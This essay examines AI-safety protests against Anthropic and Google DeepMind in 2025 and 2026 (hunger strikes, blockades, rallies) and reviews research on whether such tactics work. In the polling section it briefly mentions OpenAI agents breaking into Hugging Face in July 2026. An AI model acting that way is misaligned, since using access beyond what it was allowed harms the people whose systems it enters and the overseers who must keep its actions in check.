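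Tadepalli may also have overstated how gentle the rally was. The campaign's page accused Anthropic's people of "getting rich gambling with our lives", and Reichstadter and others ended up in handcuffs at the door. Tadepalli's criticism fits the placards and speeches better than the day as a whole.

### The case for arguing with friends

In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026), a protester who writes on LessWrong under that name, is severe about Anthropic's conduct but polite about its motives. He believed that Amodei had real convictions and had stood up for important principles, and he understood why employees who worked hard on safety resented outsiders who accused them of thinking the problem was easy.

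As he understood Anthropic's plan, the company would build the most powerful AI it could still safely control, then use that AI to improve the world's position. He did not rule out success, but he thought Anthropic had badly underestimated the technical problem and overestimated its own ability to stop at the right point. Start-up founders are usually too optimistic, and he thought society could normally tolerate their mistakes, but not in this case. He concluded that employees needed a very strong reason to keep doing their day jobs instead of spending all their time pressing their leaders or politicians to stop RSI.

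That request is harsher than most of those on the placards, and its audience is unlikely to read past an insult. Nate Soares, writing under his LessWrong username, So8res, tried another approach. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he called the company's communications "slimy" but judged the company by its leaders' own beliefs. He argued that if they think someone has to build superintelligence because nobody can stop the race, they have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change those circumstances. As an example, he cited a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon's warnings had really been about Anthropic.

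Tadepalli disliked appeals to Anthropic's moral compass, but Soares's essay makes an unfriendly one. It can also reach a wider public, because someone with no opinion about recursive self-improvement can still recognise when a company fails to do what its own stated fears require.

Safety advocates disagree about tone in large part because they disagree about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. Anthropic deserves help and constructive criticism if careful engineering and a good safety culture can make superintelligence safe, but its decency matters much less if the problem is far beyond those methods. One reader of Samin's earlier post about Anthropic had responded similarly, asking him to separate whether the company's leaders care about humanity's survival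 from whether their work makes survival more likely.

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day of the rally, argued that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies to stop them and that humanists should take the lead. Williams went well beyond Tadepalli, who still expected people of good faith at Anthropic to listen. Close ties do give advocates an incentive to go easy on a company, but they also explain how protesters knew enough about Anthropic to cite its past promises against it.

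### How far the movement was willing to go

Advocates who want to work from inside are following the movement's long-standing approach. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that historically worked mostly behind the scenes, through jobs at the leading labs, in government and at think tanks, and only turned towards protests and hunger strikes over about two years. It quotes a report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest, that called most of this advocacy "disconnected from broader public energy".

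In a Mission Local article about civil disobedience and AI safety on 2 December 2026, Pho saw a gap between the urgency of a movement "about the apocalypse" and its openness to drastic measures. The numbers at Anthropic fit that description. Police arrested about four of the more than 100 people at the rally, and ten days into his hunger strike, Callender was the only person fasting outside the building. A photograph from his eighth day shows a sign reading "Stop doing Really Stupid Idea", an insider's joke on RSI, the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.

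People who sincerely fear extinction can still refuse to fast or block a door if they think it would make a ban less likely, as Samin thought the hunger strikes would. Believing that so much is at stake gives them more reason to avoid a protest that could backfire. An outsider might still conclude from their refusal that most safety advocates don't believe what they say. Trazzi pointed out the same mismatch between words and actions in 2025, and it was one of his reasons for fasting.

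Raemon noticed that some Anthropic employees seemed to think it was not yet time to "pull out all the stops". Advocates outside the company can put off civil disobedience for the same reason. Waiting makes sense if a clearer warning will come while there is still time to act, but many people at the rally feared recursive self-improvement because it might not leave that time.

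## What research on protest says about these tactics

About three in four of the hunger strikes that major news publications reported between 1906 and 2004 had some success, but none of the men who fasted outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 got what he asked for.

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) is a comparative study of hunger strikes that drew on The New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. The typical strike in its data was small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state. In *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023), the philosopher Candice Delmas puts the study's overall success rate at 75.5%. Delmas also reports that 31.9% of the strikes took place in prison and that 48.6% of those succeeded.

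If those percentages all describe the same set of cases, strikes outside prison must have succeeded about 88% of the time for the overall rate to be 75.5%. There are good reasons to distrust the 88% figure.

### What counts as a successful hunger strike

Delmas writes that statistical studies count a strike as a success when the authorities meet the strikers' demands and as a failure when it ends without any gains. Many strikes fall between the two, so the success rate depends heavily on how researchers classify them. A looser definition of success would also explain part of the 88% figure.

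The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* (2023), which draws on interviews with former strikers, distinguishes success, meaning that the strikers won their demands, from a broader "efficacy", which includes raising awareness and building solidarity. On that basis it concludes that none of the strikes it discusses failed completely. Almost any hunger strike that people hear about would meet this standard, including the AI fasts, which newspapers covered, so the standard can't help anyone decide whether to start one.

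According to the interviews, Israeli prison authorities often conceded something to end a strike and took it back afterwards. In 2004, about 9,000 prisoners fasted for 19 days and won nothing, according to one of them. Another said the defeat put prisoners off striking until 2012 and that the authorities used it to withdraw concessions made in earlier decades. At Guantánamo Bay, prisoners suspended a strike in 2005 after winning an agreement that the camp would comply with the Geneva Conventions. They resumed it a week later because nothing had changed, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013).

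Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet were asking for a promise of a conditional pause, which Google DeepMind could easily have withdrawn later. If Demis Hassabis had made that promise to end their fast, a study that recorded only the outcome on the last day would have counted the fast as a success, even if the company had later broken the promise.

### The strikes that nobody reported

Newspapers miss most hunger strikes. In *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes*, Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues (2017) found 292 strikes in less than 11 years in the medical records of one American state prison system, 71% of which lasted three days or less. Scanlan and colleagues' data cover the world for almost a century, but Delmas describes the total only as "more than a thousand" in one essay and "thousands" in her article.

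Success rates based on newspaper reports will be too high if newspapers are more likely to report the strikes that succeed. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 strikes succeed, and that newspapers report 60% of the successes but only 5% of the failures. A researcher relying on newspapers would find 120 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 75%, when the true rate is 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong the bias is. But it is probably considerable, because newspapers have little reason to report a strike that ends after two days with nothing gained. Delmas writes in Inquest's *A Weapon of Last Resort* that prisons also record strikes erratically and often refuse to release documents about them.

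The same bias may help explain a disagreement about who goes on hunger strike. The Nation's *Starving for Justice* (2013) reports that most hunger strikers in the modern era have been prisoners, but fewer than a third of the strikes in Scanlan and colleagues' data took place in prison. Newspapers missed some strikes, and counting by strike also gives little weight to very large ones. About 30,000 Californian prisoners joined a strike in 2013 that would count as a single case.

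Other hunger strikes that made the news may be a poor comparison for the AI fasts. Journalists covered the AI fasts in the first week or so, when a hunger strike over superintelligence was a novelty. A prison strike may have to grow very large, or bring someone close to death, before a foreign newspaper mentions it, and by then the authorities are under much more pressure than Anthropic was.

### Why prisoners have more leverage

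Delmas compares the hunger striker to a mugger who gets the threat backwards and says "your money or my life!" She argues that the threat works in prison because the authorities have a duty to keep the striker alive. When a prisoner refuses food, the authorities can fulfil that duty only by giving in or using force.

Anthropic had no such duty to Guido Reichstadter, who was free to leave and eat at any time. The company also had no reason to touch him. Governments have often force-fed hunger strikers, and Delmas writes that the force-feeding at Guantánamo turned international opinion against the United States, even though most of the strikers remained locked up. The AI companies ignored the men outside their offices, which gave the public nothing comparable to be angry about.

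Even in prison, hunger strikers who won concessions often had many supporters. Kostas Sakkas, a Greek anarchist held for two and a half years without trial, stopped eating in June 2013, according to The Nation. About 6,000 people marched through Athens to support him. The government agreed to release him on bail two days after a doctor reported that he was in the "final stage" of life. "No target of protest wants that on their hands," Stephen Scanlan told the magazine. At the AI companies, Trazzi stopped after seven days, and Reichstadter, who fasted for 30, never had more than a few companions.

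Governments also learn from experience. In *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, Michael Biggs uses game theory to analyse each strike as a contest in which either the prisoner or the authorities can back down. One side did so in the vast majority of cases. In 1913 the British government found a way to avoid both concessions and deaths. Under what became known as the "Cat and Mouse" Act, it released starving suffragettes and arrested them again once they had recovered.

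Hagesæter found more systematic evidence of such learning in the thesis *Achieving justice by starvation*, which sorts strikes reported in the media into those that ended in concession, surrender, death or force. States became better at avoiding deaths after earlier strikes. Coalition governments conceded more readily, and strikers had slightly better chances in non-democratic countries. An AI company doesn't have to learn much, because a striker who is free to leave may well stop without the company doing anything. When Elliot Callender began fasting outside Anthropic in November 2026, the company had already seen a 30-day fast end without a death or a concession.

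None of this explains why free hunger strikers seem to have done so well in Scanlan and colleagues' data. They may have made smaller demands, or fasted against governments that had to worry about voters. The published percentages don't separate strikes against companies from strikes against states, so they don't give a success rate for fasts like Reichstadter's and Trazzi's.

### Using rain to measure the effect of protests

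Research on large street protests is much stronger. The main difficulty is that people tend to protest where their cause is already popular, so a county with a big march may vote differently afterwards for reasons unrelated to the march. To get around this, researchers use differences in rainfall, which are close to random. Rain keeps some people at home, and a county that gets more rain than usual on the day of a national protest should otherwise resemble one that stays dry. If the two later vote differently, the difference in protest size is a likely cause.

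Andreas Madestam and colleagues applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Using data from 2,758 counties, they found that rain on the day of the rallies reduced Republican votes in the 2010 midterms by an amount equal to 1.04% of the population (standard error 0.30). Rain did not increase the Democratic vote, so the rallies seem to have brought out more Republican voters rather than converting Democrats. *Do protests work* (Dickens, 2025) reviews the paper but incorrectly gives the election year as 2012.

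Madestam and colleagues checked whether rain on the day of the rallies predicted the results of the 2008 election, which had already happened, and it did not. They also repeated the analysis with rainfall on 627 other dates. Rain on the actual day had a larger effect than rain on almost any other date, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

Omar Wasow's 2020 paper on Black protests in the 1960s is often cited as evidence both that violent protest backfires and that peaceful protest works, but its evidence for the first claim is stronger. Wasow used differences in rainfall to estimate that violent protests cut the Democratic vote among white people by 5.56 percentage points. For nonviolent protests, he only compared counties that had them with similar counties that did not, and voters in the counties with protests may already have been changing their minds.

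Dickens found five studies that used the weather in this way. The table gives the effect of each protest, estimated by comparing places with better and worse weather for protesting.

| Protest | Researchers | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Hungerman and Moorthy | Support for environmental spending up 0.90 points | 0.53 |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Wasow | Democratic vote among white people down 5.56 points | 2.48 |
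| Tea Party, 2009 | Madestam and colleagues | Republican votes up by 1.04% of the population | 0.30 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Larreboure and González | Vote share of female candidates up 2.48 points | 0.64 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Klein Teeselink and Melios | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | 1.2 |

The results vary in quality. Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, so the researchers used a combination of other weather measures, which leaves more room for error. The Black Lives Matter study failed a test like the one Madestam and colleagues passed, because rainfall also appeared to affect the vote in six of nine periods when the protests were not at their height. Dickens left that study out of his calculations, although he had rated its quality as high.

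Dickens combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found an average gain of 1.59 percentage points, though for Earth Day he used attitudes to the environment in place of votes. To allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, he added an imaginary null result for each real one, which halved the estimate to 0.80. He bases his 90% confidence in large nonviolent protests on this review and limits it to "certain contexts". He had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and said he would prefer to find that protests work, but he published his code and pointed out the review's weaknesses.

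### From millions of marchers to a few people at a door

All five studies covered large, nationwide protests in the United States. Dickens warns that the results may not extend to small or local protests, or to demands far outside mainstream politics. The results also leave him undecided about hunger strikes.

Madestam and colleagues' findings on Tea Party protests and votes are a poor fit for these protests, because nobody was voting on whether Anthropic should stop and the company's chief executive isn't elected. Their results imply between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each additional protester. At that rate, the 200 or so people Trazzi expected at the July 2026 march would have produced about 2,500 votes, and the three men who fasted in September 2025 about 38.

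The protesters also wanted to influence the kinds of decisions for which there is the least evidence. In a 2022 literature review that Dickens assessed, James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab had medium confidence that protest movements can change votes and public opinion, but low confidence that they can change policy or policymakers' beliefs. None of the weather studies that Dickens used tested effects on policy, policymakers' beliefs or company decisions.

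Erica Chenoweth's research, from which Stop AI took its 3.5% target, covers campaigns even less like the group's. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a graduate student's analysis of a dataset that Chenoweth helped to build, says that every campaign in it tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win self-determination, and had at least 1,000 participants at some point. Stop AI, with about 20 members and volunteers, is too small to qualify. Because the dataset leaves out groups that stay that small, it can't show how often small groups grow into mass movements.

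Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Holmberg cites Chenoweth's estimates that 65% succeeded in the 1990s but only 34% since 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3% over the same period. Chenoweth suspects that movements now depend too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to organise quickly over social media but put less pressure on the authorities than strikes.

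The idea of leverage may still apply to AI companies. Holmberg uses a framework in which a campaign needs leverage, the ability to disrupt something its opponent depends on. Governments depend on soldiers and police, and a 2008 study by Maria Stephan and Chenoweth found that campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed if the security forces defected. An AI company depends on a few researchers who would be hard to replace. Reichstadter's hope of finding ten people of integrity at Anthropic therefore fits this research better than Stop AI's plan to recruit 12 million Americans, although nobody has estimated how many researchers would have to leave.

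### Disruptive tactics and the radical flank

Blocking a door gets attention but may reduce support for the movement. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff call this the activist's dilemma. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns. Participants identified less with a cause when its supporters used extreme tactics, defined as those people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a related paper, also counts inflammatory rhetoric as extreme.

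Stop AI's blockades fit that description, although chaining one door of a closed office is milder than blocking traffic. The group's accusations of murder fit it better. A hunger strike is harder to classify because it is highly unusual but harms only the striker and obstructs no one. These experiments don't show whether people would find it less objectionable than a blockade for that reason or find it disturbing.

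A movement's extreme members can also affect how people see its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. In 2022 the sociologist Brent Simpson, with Willer and Feinberg, reported two experiments with 2,772 participants on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Reading about a group with a radical agenda but ordinary tactics did not have the same effect.

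If this applies to AI, PauseAI might gain from Stop AI's blockades but not from its demand for a permanent ban. But PauseAI would gain only if the public could tell the two groups apart, and newspapers often confused them.

Later experiments gave less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants a fake newspaper article about a protest, with or without a radical group. In Britain, 485 people read about opposition to a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the radical group's presence increased support for the moderates. In the United States, 455 people read about opposition to fracking, and the radicals lost support without the same benefit to the moderates. American participants who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Most of the prominent criticism of the AI hunger strikes also came from people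 who feared superintelligence.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can dislike a protester, support a more moderate group and keep the same opinion of the policy. Surveys about Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads to stop new oil and gas projects, measured several of these reactions during real protests:

- Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 British people each, before, during and after protests in spring 2022. Support for climate policies did not fall.
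- Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after found that those who became more aware of the group also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and supported it more.
- *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* combined opinion surveys with an analysis of media coverage. The group won a great deal of publicity and did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's plan to cut emissions to net zero. Its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

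The first result rules out a large backlash but not a small one, because two surveys of 2,000 people each can easily differ by up to three percentage points by chance. The M25 surveys also had no comparison group that missed the news, and the United Nations held its annual climate summit that same month, which may have affected the results. Comparing people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil changed by different amounts only partly solves this problem.

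British people had also been hearing about climate change for decades when Just Stop Oil began, so blocking a motorway was unlikely to change their minds about it. Many people who saw a headline about the AI fasts had probably never considered whether superintelligence might kill them, so their opinions may be easier to change, in either direction.

A protest may reduce support for its cause among people who reject its premise. Researchers surveyed 240 students at an American university, some on the day of a racial justice protest and others a week earlier at the same time and place. Among students who thought racism was not a problem on campus, those surveyed on the day of the protest were less supportive of efforts against racism. Passers-by who think human extinction from AI is science fiction might respond similarly to a hunger strike.

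*New study reveals public’s feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in *npj Climate Action* which found that support for civil disobedience may depend on how appropriate people consider the tactic and its target. The AI protesters had an advantage here over people who block commuters, because they sat outside the companies they were criticising. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* adds that the media are more likely to discuss the substance of a protest if they see it as legitimate. This supports Mikhail Samin's concern that a fast would need public legitimacy to work.

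### Violence

The evidence against violence is more consistent. Besides Wasow's result, Dickens discusses a 2021 review of 16 studies by Seyed Nima Orazani and colleagues. Most of the studies were experiments in which people read about protests, and participants supported a cause more when the protesters were nonviolent. The average difference was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, so the true effect is probably fairly small. People may also react differently to a riot near their home than to an article they read in an experiment.

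The protests Wasow studied involved large crowds, whereas a man acting alone threw the firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Voters may find it easier to separate one attacker from a movement, particularly if the movement condemns him. But people who know little about opponents of AI besides the firebombing may not make that distinction.

Holmberg also cites Kirssa Cline Ryckman's finding that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to turn violent if they contain a group capable of organised violence and are making no progress. Stop AI had no armed wing, but Sam Kirchner's reported complaint that nonviolence wasn't working resembles the second condition. If the pattern holds for small groups, setting nearly impossible goals could make violence more likely.

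### What the public already thinks about superintelligence

Polls suggest that most Americans already shared the protesters' wariness of superhuman AI. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation.

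The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the 64% combines support for PauseAI's position with support for Stop AI's, so it doesn't show how many people want a permanent ban. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one, while YouGov's polls on similar questions found somewhat higher support. These surveys all predate the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September, so opinion may have shifted since.

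Much of this support predates the 2025 hunger strikes, so they can't have created it. If most people already agree but rarely think about the subject, a protest can still help by making it more important to them, much as the Tea Party rallies seem to have got sympathetic voters to turn out. A poll measuring only support for a pause would miss that effect.

### How to measure the effect of the AI protests

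None of the studies above measured the effect of the AI protests. Researchers could not use differences in rainfall to estimate it, because the fasts took place on only two pavements and the larger march was in San Francisco in July, when the city gets almost no rain. Other methods could answer parts of the question.

The easiest study would be an experiment with news articles. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a hunger strike outside an AI company, a lawful march, a blocked door, a researcher's resignation or, as a control, an unrelated subject. All the articles on AI would include the same argument about the danger. Participants would then say how likely they thought extinction was, whether they supported a conditional pause and whether they would contact a politician. A second version of the hunger strike article could leave out the scientific reasons for concern,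 to test Samin's claim that fasting doesn't convey them.

Such an experiment would need roughly 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Orazani and colleagues found in unpublished studies, and about 1,600 per group to detect an effect half that size. The researchers should question everyone again a few weeks later, because a reaction that disappears by then is of little use to a campaign.

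Researchers could still study press coverage of the 2025 fasts by collecting every article about them and recording whether it mentioned the strikers' demand, the condition attached to it and any reason for thinking AI dangerous. They could then check whether outlets that covered the fasts later wrote more about superintelligence than similar outlets that didn't cover them. This would show how much attention the strikers gained and how much of their argument the press reported.

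Trazzi thought his protest had worked inside the companies, where effects are hardest to measure. Researchers would have to survey employees anonymously before and after a fast and compare them with another group, such as staff at another office of the same company who did not walk past the striker every morning. A company is unlikely to allow this, but an outside organisation could recruit employees directly, as the organisers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter did in 2026. The surveys would have to start before the next hunger strike, because people asked a year later what changed their minds often don't remember.
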